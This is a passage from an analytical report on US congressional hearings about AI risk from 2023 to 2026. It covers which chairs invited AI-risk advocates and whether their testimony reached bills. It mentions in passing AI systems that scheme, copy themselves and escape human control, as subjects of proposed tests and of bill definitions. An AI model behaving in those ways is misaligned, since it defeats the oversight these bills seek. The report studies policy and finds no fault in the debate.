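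Some Republican-led panels did hear an advocate. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, testified to the House China committee in June 2025. In April 2026 he joined a House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable, days after Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Beall warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not act on national security, according to SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Gathered Quietly to Talk About AI* (2026). Republican chairs may have found him easier to invite because he could make his case in terms of national security and competition.

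By September 2026 Republican leaders were turning against warnings about AI risk. Trump told Nvidia's Jensen Huang on 14 September that the idea of an AI takeover was "a hoax". The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained of "alarmism without solutions" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). Hawley called three advocates to testify anyway. Over the whole period, advocates have had three of 13 named Senate witness seats under Republicans and three of 25 under Democrats. The witness lists for the Republican years are too incomplete to show that Republicans were more welcoming, but party control alone can't explain these numbers.

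### Individual chairs

The chair signs the invitation, so the public record shows who invited each advocate, though not who first suggested the name.

| When | Who invited them | Advocates |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Blumenthal, with Hawley as ranking member | Bengio, Russell |
| October and December 2023 | Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young | Tegmark, Bengio, Bourgon, Russell |
| September 2024 | Blumenthal, with Hawley as ranking member | Saunders |
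| June 2025 | Moolenaar | Beall |
| 16 September 2026 | Sanders | Cotra, Hinton, Tegmark |
| 30 September 2026 | Hawley | Hobbhahn, Kokotajlo, Painter |

Seven senators account for 13 of the 14 seats. The other is Beall's, and the China committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, may have wanted him there at least as much as the chairman did. Krishnamoorthi told the hearing that he was working on an "AGI Safety Act", according to Transformer.

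Blumenthal and Hawley stand out even more when the forums are excluded. Advocates had six of the 26 witness seats (23%) at hearings that either senator chaired, and one of 46 (2%) at all other hearings. Hawley also continued to address the subject after he changed subcommittees.

Hawley had been a chairman since January 2025, though, and his hearings that year on copyright and chatbots show that he was still interested in AI companies. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Chairman Hawley Exposes AI Chatbots for Harming Children* (2025) lists parents, psychologists and "AI safety experts" for the chatbot hearing. Because the hearing was about harm to children, these experts were probably there to discuss the safety of young users. According to Akin, Blumenthal, now in the minority, used the hearing to ask for tests before companies release a chatbot. Russell had asked him for proof of safety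 before release two years earlier.

The count of 26 seats excludes Hawley's two 2025 hearings because the record used here doesn't give their full witness lists. If those hearings had ten witnesses in total and no advocates, the share at Blumenthal's and Hawley's hearings would drop to 17%, still far above the rate elsewhere. Who chairs a hearing therefore makes a large difference to whether advocates appear at all, but it doesn't explain why Hawley waited twenty months to call any.

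### Maturity of the subject

Dye found that committees call fewer professors and more witnesses from think tanks and agencies as an issue becomes familiar. Ban and colleagues found that committees call more witnesses from trade associations when a hearing is about a particular bill. AI was new to most committees in 2023, and there were hundreds of AI bills by 2026, so both changes ought to appear in the witness lists.

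| Witness's employer | 2023 and 2024 | January 2025 to 21 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 11 (32%) | 4 (13%) |
| Think tanks | 2 (6%) | 14 (44%) |
| Trade groups | 6 (18%) | 1 (3%) |
| Companies | 11 (32%) | 8 (25%) |
| Others | 4 (12%) | 5 (16%) |
| Total | 34 | 32 |

Professors did give way to think tanks. The later figures probably exaggerate this, because think tanks advertise their staff's testimony, and Adam Thierer alone fills four of the 14 think tank seats. But at the five hearings with complete lists, where publicity can't distort the count, think tanks had seven of the 18 seats and universities had none. (Toner counts as a university witness here. Counting her as a think tank witness would move one seat in the first column and two in the second.)

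Trade groups, however, lost seats when they would have been expected to gain them. This was probably partly because most of these hearings were still about AI in general or China, not a bill that associations would want to support or fight. Companies may also have stopped needing associations to speak for them once their own chief executives appeared regularly.

The same shift in employers appears among the advocates. Two of the three who testified in 2023 and 2024, Bengio and Russell, were professors. Beall, Painter, Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo, who testified later, all work for advocacy or research organizations outside universities. Growing familiarity with AI may well explain what kind of advocate committees call, but it can't explain how many they call. A gradual process would have brought in people like Beall steadily through 2025, and he was the only one until the break-in.

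### Reputation after FTX and the OpenAI board crisis

FTX collapsed in November 2022, before any of these hearings, and eight months later Blumenthal gave two advocates most of the seats on a panel. The scandal may have hurt the movement's donations and reputation, but it can't explain a decline in advocates' appearances that began more than two years after it.

The timing of the OpenAI board crisis fits better. If the crisis had put senators off risk advocates, the eighth forum, held about two weeks after Altman's return, was an obvious place for that to show. But the forum included Malo Bourgon, whose institute has taken the most pessimistic position in the field. The hosts may have invited him before the crisis, since Schumer had announced the subject in June and nobody has published the invitation dates. In that case, excluding him would have meant withdrawing his invitation, which is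 more awkward than never sending one, so his attendance shows only that the hosts did not think the crisis serious enough to withdraw it. The forum also included Okezue Bell, a critic of effective altruism.

In Toner's case, the crisis helped. Blumenthal wanted insiders for his September 2024 hearing, and Hawley asked her about her time on the board that dismissed Altman. Committees have called her twice more since then, which suggests that a link to the episode did not disqualify witnesses, since hers was especially close.

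Some officials publicly criticized the advocates' side, but not over testimony. On 14 December 2023, eight days after the doomsday forum, members of both parties on the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency setting up the AI Safety Institute. They objected to its planned research partnership with the RAND Corporation, a think tank. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that they faulted the agency for a lack of transparency and for not announcing a competition. They also questioned the quality of outside AI safety research and said the groups behind it "hide behind secrecy". Politico described RAND as having ties to effective altruism, but the lawmakers' reported complaints were about method and procedure.

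Distrust of this research would have given a committee a reason not to call the researchers, but the House Science hearing in the sample already had no advocates in October 2023, before the crisis and the letter.

Other critics at the time thought the movement had too much access. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* described its followers as "dominating" how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* traced the funding of the Horizon Institute, which places fellows in government. That funding included $11.8 million in 2023 from a foundation run by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. If any of those fellows suggested witnesses, a witness list would not show it.

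The closest case of exclusion happened in the executive branch. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute. He lasted four days. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* says the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic. The department's public explanation, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), was that it had decided to go in a different direction. Neither article gives effective altruism as the reason.

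Officials attacked effective altruism by name in September 2026. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) quotes a Pentagon under secretary, Emil Michael, saying the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). A week later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported an effort to make Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism", although Scribner notes that he has never called himself an effective altruist.

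None of these remarks was about a witness, and no member of Congress appears to have publicly cited a link to effective altruism as a reason to keep someone off a panel. Two weeks after the Pentagon's slogan, most of the witnesses on Hawley's panel came from a field that the movement had helped to shape and fund. Forlini reads the attacks as an attempt to discredit worry about AI before it leads to legislation. If that is right, the hostility was partly a response to the advocates' growing audience, and it does little to explain why so few of them had testified in 2025.

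Staff can drop a name from a witness list without leaving a record, so attacks on reputations could have affected the choice of witnesses without leaving evidence. But this explanation would have to account for why the attacks influenced committees in 2025 and failed to in September 2026, when they were loudest.

### Events

Panels often changed soon after an incident, as they would if incidents drove the choice of witnesses. The hearing on election deepfakes came three months after robocalls imitating Biden, and a House hearing on DeepSeek came less than three months after the company released its R1 model. The advocates returned ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and the Senate was in recess for about half that time.

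The choice of experts also seems linked to the break-in. Axios reported that two outside AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, had investigated it. METR's president testified to Hawley, and Cotra, who had helped with the investigation, briefed senators for Sanders. Hawley also chose Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo, who had not investigated the break-in, so he was looking for more than an account of the incident. According to Kapko, Hawley's letter to Altman had already said that he would examine "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products".

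That letter also shows how hard it is to isolate the break-in's effect. The Anthropic researchers' warnings came out the same week, and within days Amodei, Altman and Musk had called for the industry to slow work on its most advanced models. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) credits the attacks with keeping AI near the top of the agenda for both parties. The warnings from inside the companies could also have contributed to that, and the break-in may have partly prompted them.

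Such events did not always lead committees to call advocates, though. A week after the disclosure, the Senate Commerce Committee discussed the break-in with Ramzanali and called no advocate. In June, two months after Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a House subcommittee held its hearing on AI security without one.

### What the dates rule out

The dates rule out FTX as the cause of the later fall. Party control alone doesn't explain the changes either, since Republican chairs invited Beall and Hawley's three witnesses. Growing familiarity with AI could explain the move from professors to think tanks, but not the sudden return of advocates. The board crisis explains the changes poorly, and the public statements don't support it as a cause.

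It is hard to tell whether the chair or the break-in changed the choice of witnesses. Hawley, who had spent two years on AI hearings beside Blumenthal, was the only chair in the sample to respond to the break-in with a panel of advocates. Before the break-in, he held hearings on copyright and chatbots. After it, a hearing under a different chair had Ramzanali as a witness. The most likely explanation is that the panel required both the incident, which supplied the subject, and a chair who already knew whom to ask. That explanation rests on very few cases, and one more hearing could change it.

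### Democratic control in 2027

Both chambers change hands when the new Congress meets in January. By 10 November, Democrats had won at least 250 House seats and at least 54 in the Senate, according to K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). House committees usually reflect the balance of the whole chamber, so Democrats will chair them and hold large majorities on them. Senate Democrats will choose their chairs mainly by seniority. With Richard Durbin retiring, Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate* names Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island as the likely chairman of the Judiciary Committee. Whether Blumenthal gets his old subcommittee back will matter more to the advocates.

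Some of their former hosts and listeners are also gaining power. Schumer survived a challenge from Chris Van Hollen and will be majority leader again. *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026) lists Sanders and Tammy Baldwin as members of his team. Baldwin was one of the two senators who joined the hosts at the doomsday forum. As leader, Schumer could hold forums again without asking any committee.

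The advocates may not gain from this. Jenner & Block list the Democrats' early themes as oversight, costs, health care and the Iran war. K&L Gates expect Robert Garcia, the likely chairman of House Oversight, to look into surveillance pricing and companies' misuse of personal data, which are subjects for AI ethics and civil rights witnesses. But the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reports that the party wants action because AI is developing so fast.

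| If this drives invitations | Look for this in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Party control | Democratic chairs call advocates on committees that never did before, without a new incident |
| Individual chairs | Nearly all invitations still come from Blumenthal, Schumer and Sanders |
| Maturity | Trade groups and unions gain seats at hearings on particular bills, and professors stay rare |
| Reputation | Advocates with known ties to effective altruism get fewer seats than people who give the same warning without them |
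| Events | Advocates vanish in quiet months and return after the next incident |

Party control and the committee chairs will change on the same day, so either could cause a rise in invitations to advocates. The Republicans' choice of witnesses will help to show which did. Hawley will be in the minority and will need his Republican colleagues' agreement to call a witness. If they give their few witness seats to advocates without a Republican chairman pushing for it, interest in AI risk will have spread beyond the senators who have done most of the inviting so far.

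## From testimony to the text of bills

AI risk advocates have asked Congress for licenses, mandatory tests, off-switches and a halt to building AI smarter than people. Bills and policy documents since 2023 contain provisions that resemble some of these requests. Senators may have taken the advocates' advice, or they may have invited people who would ask for what the senators already wanted.

### Research on testimony and lawmaking

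Most studies of hearings, including those by Ban and colleagues and by Dye, only count who testifies. *Impact of Interest Group Testimony on Lawmaking in Congress*, Kasniunas's 2009 dissertation at Loyola University Chicago, examines both interest groups' access to hearings and their influence on committees, using separate data for each. To study access, she used lobbying disclosures to find groups that had tried to testify before House committees between 1997 and 2004. To study influence, she coded the testimony that groups gave to six committees and their subcommittees in three Congresses between 1993 and 2004, and modeled whether the committees adopted the groups' recommendations.

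She expected rich and well-known groups to get more access and to have more of their recommendations adopted. They did get more access, but their resources made no difference to adoption. Adoption depended on the committee's ideology, its partisanship and the experience of its chair. Groups made real recommendations in their testimony but had little success in changing bills at markup, the meeting where a committee amends a bill and votes on it.

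Her data are more than twenty years old, cover only the House, and leave out professors who testify as individuals, such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that three of the five seats at Hawley's September 2026 hearing carried three fifths of the influence. What helps a group get a seat may not help it when the committee writes the bill.

Research on environmental groups looks more encouraging for advocates at first. LegBranch's *Learning about legislative learning* describes a study of every House hearing on environmental protection from 1988 to 2014 and every organization that testified. On average, about one more environmental group testified at hearings on a specific bill than at exploratory or investigative hearings, a bigger difference than for other kinds of organizations. The researchers conclude that members turn to these groups for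 their expertise when writing laws.

The study illustrates this with two hearings that the House Natural Resources Committee held in 2011. One was a general hearing on drilling for oil in an Alaskan wildlife refuge, and its witnesses included an environmental group, a labor union and a trucking company. The other was on bills to protect tigers, rhinos, apes and turtles, and four of its six witnesses came from environmental groups. But a committee considering a bill to protect apes would naturally invite people who work with them, whatever it thought of their politics. The study measures invitations, so it can't show whether the groups changed the bills.

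AI risk advocates may not have the same advantage. Ban and colleagues found that researchers make up a smaller share of witnesses at hearings on bills than at other hearings, while unions and associations make up a larger share. Most AI risk advocates work for research organizations, which lack the large memberships of the Audubon Society or the Sierra Club. The environmental researchers think that protests and rallies influence which problems lawmakers take up, while testimony helps lawmakers choose how to solve them. If the same holds for AI, testimony would influence the details of a bill more than its subject.

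### When the sponsor picks the witness

A hearing can make a senator's own idea look like a witness's advice. In July 2023, Blumenthal told the witnesses that he and Hawley had discussed giving people the right to sue AI companies. He hoped the witnesses would support the idea, conceded that they weren't lawyers, and then announced, "I see nodding heads, for the record." Six weeks later, the two senators included the right to sue in their framework for an AI law. The printed record therefore shows three experts agreeing with an idea that came from the senators.

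After Dario Amodei recommended securing the supply chain for AI chips, Senator Josh Hawley asked him whether Congress should restrict or ban components made in China. Amodei said he didn't know much about that and worried more about American technology ending up in the wrong places. Hawley nevertheless took Amodei's recommendation as support for "strategic decoupling" from China. In 2025 he sponsored the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists among proposed restrictions on developers.

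A rough calculation shows why such matches are weak evidence. The strength of a match depends on how likely it would be if the witness had influence, divided by how likely it would be if the witness had none. Suppose a senator who already favors testing would put it in a bill eight times out of ten anyway, and nine times out of ten after hearing a witness ask for it. Finding it in the bill then multiplies the odds of influence by only 9/8, or about 1.1. For an odd and specific request that the senator would have thought of one time in a hundred, but would adopt one time in five after hearing it, the multiplier is 20. (These numbers are invented.)

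Three things would therefore count for more than agreement:

- Distinctive wording, or an unusual number, that appears in testimony and then in a bill.
- A sponsor who held a different view on the record before hearing the witness.
- A sponsor's own account of where an idea came from. This is weaker, because crediting a witness costs a senator nothing and makes the bill look well researched.

Even good evidence that a bill drew on testimony may lead back to a group of people for whom the witness spoke. In his statement to the doomsday forum, Bengio thanked 13 people for their feedback.

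### Licensing and a new regulator in 2023

When John Kennedy told the witnesses on 16 May 2023 to name two or three reforms, Sam Altman proposed an agency that would license any AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke licenses. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety tests before release, such as testing whether a model could copy itself and escape. Gary Marcus asked for a Cabinet-level organization and a safety review like the one for new drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

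None of the three was an AI risk advocate by the narrow count. In July, Bengio asked for licenses that came with standard duties to assess and reduce harm. Russell supported licensing, third-party testing and a national agency that same month, but he described them as ideas the committee had already discussed.

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The text is available as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals. The framework would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a license, they would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing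 data and reporting incidents. The body could audit these companies, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules.

Many others wanted something similar. At the May hearing, Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power and argued for an agency that could grant and withdraw licenses. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had introduced a bill for a digital commission the year before, while he was in the House. In June, the executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Helen Toner's think tank, told the House Science Committee that the country might need a new body to license AI software. CSET pointed to that testimony when it commented on the framework, but this is its own account of its relevance. On the day of the July hearing, the Future of Life Institute's *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI* (Aguirre, 2023) urged Congress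 to regulate at once and offered five principles for oversight.

Blumenthal seems to have changed his mind, at least partly. He opened the May hearing by proposing transparency, limits on use and legal liability, and did not mention an agency. At the end he said that for every success in government regulation "you can think of five failures", and that companies would "run circles" around an agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. By July he had "come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, he listed licensing and a new entity among the standards gaining support from both parties, "building on our previous hearing".

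Something probably shifted his position between May and July, and the May testimony is a plausible cause. But he had doubted underfunded agencies rather than opposed agencies in principle, and the advocates had barely been heard by then. If a witness persuaded him, it was more likely Altman or Marcus. Altman, whose company the agency would license, may have done more for licensing than Bengio or Russell did.

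The framework's omissions are easier to identify. Bengio had asked for research on "countermeasures" against rogue AI. Blumenthal, who had read the written statements, used the same word in his opening remarks and later asked the witnesses whether a new agency should do this research. This is the clearest case of a senator taking up an advocate's request, but the framework does not include it. It also omits Russell's kill switch and recalls, and Bengio's demand for as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable. It does include "safety brakes", but these are notices to people affected by an AI decision and a right to human review. It also includes Russell's proposed right to know whether one is talking to a machine, though Altman and Montgomery had supported the same idea in May.

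Blumenthal explicitly credited witnesses for one bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. He said in July that panelists had told the subcommittee that Section 230, the liability shield for websites, should not apply to AI, and that he and Hawley had introduced the bill "based on that feedback". But his account may exaggerate the witnesses' part. In May, before any witness spoke, he had cited Section 230 as a past mistake, and he said later that day that he had advocated abolishing it about 15 years earlier. Altman's answer was also less definite than Blumenthal's account suggests. He told senators that he didn't think Section 230 was "even the right framework" and wanted a totally new approach, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

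### Long-term risk in the Senate AI roadmap

The doomsday forum of December 2023 is a better test because the advocates made many specific requests. Five months later, the four hosts published the Senate AI roadmap. The table compares the advocates' written requests with the closest passages in the roadmap.

| Request, December 2023 | Closest passage, May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Developers prove safety before full training (Bengio) or release (Russell) | Companies should test in detail and not release systems that fail industry standards |
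| Compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities (Bourgon) | Committees should work out when to require evaluation before release |
| Registration above a threshold of computing power (Bengio) | Committees should explore "proxy metrics" where tests can't measure capabilities |
| A regulator decides on open-source release (Bengio) | Committees should investigate open and closed release |
| Government-funded safety laboratories in several democracies (Bengio) | Committees should write legislation on international AI research institutes |
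| A chip registry and more money for export controls (Bourgon) | Funding for the export control bureau, and a look at security mechanisms on chips |
| Licensing (Bourgon), off-switches (Bengio, Russell) and recalls (Russell) | Nothing comparable |

Nearly every request has some counterpart in the roadmap, so the hosts seem to have considered the subjects the advocates raised. They wrote that the forums had informed the roadmap and that guests had proposed several ways to classify risk, including by the amount of computation. But they turned demands for rules into suggestions that companies could ignore or committees might study. The hosts chose an approach based on what AI systems can do, which is closer to the Anthropic policy that Jared Kaplan had offered as a prototype than to anything Bourgon wanted. They also wanted the approach to protect proprietary information and allow continued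 innovation.

The passage on AGI may owe more to a skeptic, Hodan Omaar, than to the advocates. The hosts encouraged committees to define AGI with the help of experts, estimate its likelihood and the size of its risks, and then develop a policy. Omaar's proposed institute would have followed much the same order by defining AGI, devising tests for it and planning a response. The similarity doesn't prove that the hosts took the idea from her, since anyone unsure about AGI might start with a definition, but her proposal matches the passage at least as closely as anything from the advocates.

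The hosts put the AGI passage in the chapter on national security. The same chapter includes the document's most drastic idea, which is to work out when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does with certain nuclear information. The chapter on AI risks is a little over a page long and mentions neither extinction nor alignment. Schumer had singled out alignment research when he closed the doomsday forum, but the hosts replaced it with support for research on "the risks posed by various AI system capabilities".

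One request reached the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's recommendations intact. Guests at the second forum had agreed that annual federal spending on AI should rise to $32 billion, and the working group began its recommendations by calling for at least $32 billion a year for civilian AI innovation. The figure came from the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose chair, Eric Schmidt, later attended two of the forums.

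The hosts wrote that a shared recognition of AI's benefits and risks, including "potential doomsday scenarios", had brought them together early in that Congress. The advocates therefore didn't need to persuade them to discuss catastrophe. They still needed a commitment to binding rules, and they didn't get one.

### Testing advanced models

In his opening statement in May 2023, before any witness in his series had testified, Blumenthal said Congress ought to require AI companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. Altman and Marcus then asked for tests before release. In July, Amodei said that before release, new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests", some of them run by third parties and government security experts.

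On 29 September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a program to test AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) on request. Nobody could release such a system without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

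The bill is weaker than Amodei's request in one important way, because it sets no passing standard for the tests. A company that took part and gave the department what it wanted could release a model that had performed badly on them. The bill also puts the government in charge of testing, which Bengio had argued against. Licensing was the centerpiece of the 2023 framework, but under the bill it is only a measure the department might recommend to Congress within 360 days. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

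The legislative language, however, had moved much closer to the advocates' position. The 2023 framework contains nothing about AI escaping human control. The 2025 bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" and "artificial superintelligence". It would require the department to advise Congress on whether AI could "pose existential threats to humanity" and to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, potentially including nationalization. Few advocates had publicly asked Congress for anything that strong. The bill's definition of loss of control covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, so an ordinary bug might qualify.

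The bill also defines "scheming behavior", a term from research on AI risk. Marius Hobbhahn explained the term to Hawley's subcommittee only in September 2026, a year after the bill, so the drafters must have learned it another way, perhaps through published research or conversations with staff. This is the best evidence in any of the four cases that the field's ideas affected the text of a bill, but the term can't be traced to a particular witness, and researchers at AI companies also use it.

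Hawley's position had also shifted. At the July 2023 hearing he listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security, and asked nothing about catastrophe. Two years later he sponsored a bill on existential threats. By then he had sat beside Blumenthal while Bengio, Russell, Toner and William Saunders testified. Their testimony may well have contributed to the shift, but the news, Blumenthal's persistence and whatever Hawley heard in private could have contributed too.

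Other borrowed wording in these bills did not come from witnesses. The threshold of 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" appeared in the same words in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, five weeks before Bengio asked for a computing threshold at the doomsday forum. A broader bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office includes sections called "Obligation to participate; enforcement and penalties" and "Advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program", exactly the headings that Hawley and Blumenthal had used. Blackburn had heard the advocates at two hearings, but she probably took the headings from her colleagues' bill.

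### The bill to ban superintelligence

*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 23 September 2026 that lawmakers had unveiled legislation to permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Sanders had held a private briefing with Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra a week earlier.

A week is too short for the briefing to have produced a bill creating a government department. Sanders had already proposed legislation to pause AI development, and Tegmark had spoken at his public event in April. The briefing looks like preparation for the launch, so that colleagues could hear the case before Sanders asked for their support.

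Others had made related requests years before. Marcus wanted a Cabinet-level body in May 2023, and Bourgon's international coalition would have held off until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe to continue. Sanders's ban is stricter in that it is permanent. If an advocate persuaded him, it was before September 2026, but the public record doesn't show when.

### Meetings, lobbyists and paid fellows

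Much of the advice that goes into a bill never appears in a hearing record. At the May 2023 hearing, Blumenthal thanked Altman and Montgomery for having met senators privately, "in helping to guide what we're going to do". Cory Booker mentioned that he had sat down with Altman before. At least two senators had therefore talked with him before he asked for a licensing agency in public, which makes it harder still to say that his testimony changed Blumenthal's mind. Kennedy asked him to send more information about safety tests, and Altman agreed, so the exchange continued out of public view. (Altman's planned meeting with Mark Warner in July 2026 is a later example.)

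Advocates can also influence bills through congressional staff, who do much of the drafting. Mike Capps estimated that about 80 staff were taking notes at the seventh forum, according to Lazzaro. An advocate who convinces one of them may have more effect than one who impresses a senator for five minutes.

Lobbyists must file public reports on their spending and the issues they raise, but don't have to name the members or staff they met. Kasniunas could use such filings to find out which groups wanted to testify. The filings would also show which AI bills the Center for AI Policy and OpenAI lobbied on, but not whose arguments persuaded anyone.

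The most disputed channel of influence is money for staff. In October 2023, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute was paying for fellows at the House Science and Senate Commerce committees. Critics worried that its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, was in effect paying for staff in the offices that would write AI rules.

One reply is that a fellow takes instructions from the committee, not the funder, and that Congress has been short of technical staff since it closed the Office of Technology Assessment. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others were also helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

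The two committees' actions are some evidence that fellows did not control them. Neither the Senate Commerce hearing of September 2023 nor the House Science hearing that October had an AI risk advocate as a witness. In December, members of both parties on the House Science Committee attacked the planned partnership with RAND. Fellows could still have helped draft a clause or brought a paper to a member's attention, which is how a word like "scheming" might get into a bill.

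Witness counts are a limited measure because the advocates' share of private conversations could have been much larger or smaller than their share of the seats. Companies can afford more lobbyists, while foundations concerned about AI risk have paid for research, campaigns and staff. No public record totals both sides' efforts.

### What became law

Neither the testing bill nor the superintelligence ban appears to have become law as of December 2026. The 2023 framework and the Senate AI roadmap were never bills. In February 2026, AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) listed the testing bill as proposed, and Blumenthal was still promoting government tests at Hawley's hearing in September. Two weeks before that hearing, PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) noted that Congress had not yet agreed on meaningful safeguards. Bills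 expire when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them after the new Congress meets in January.

In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Blumenthal and Hawley had listed such deepfakes in their framework, and the forum hosts had supported legislation on them. The act deals with a present harm that had identifiable victims, and no AI risk advocate had made such a law a main request.
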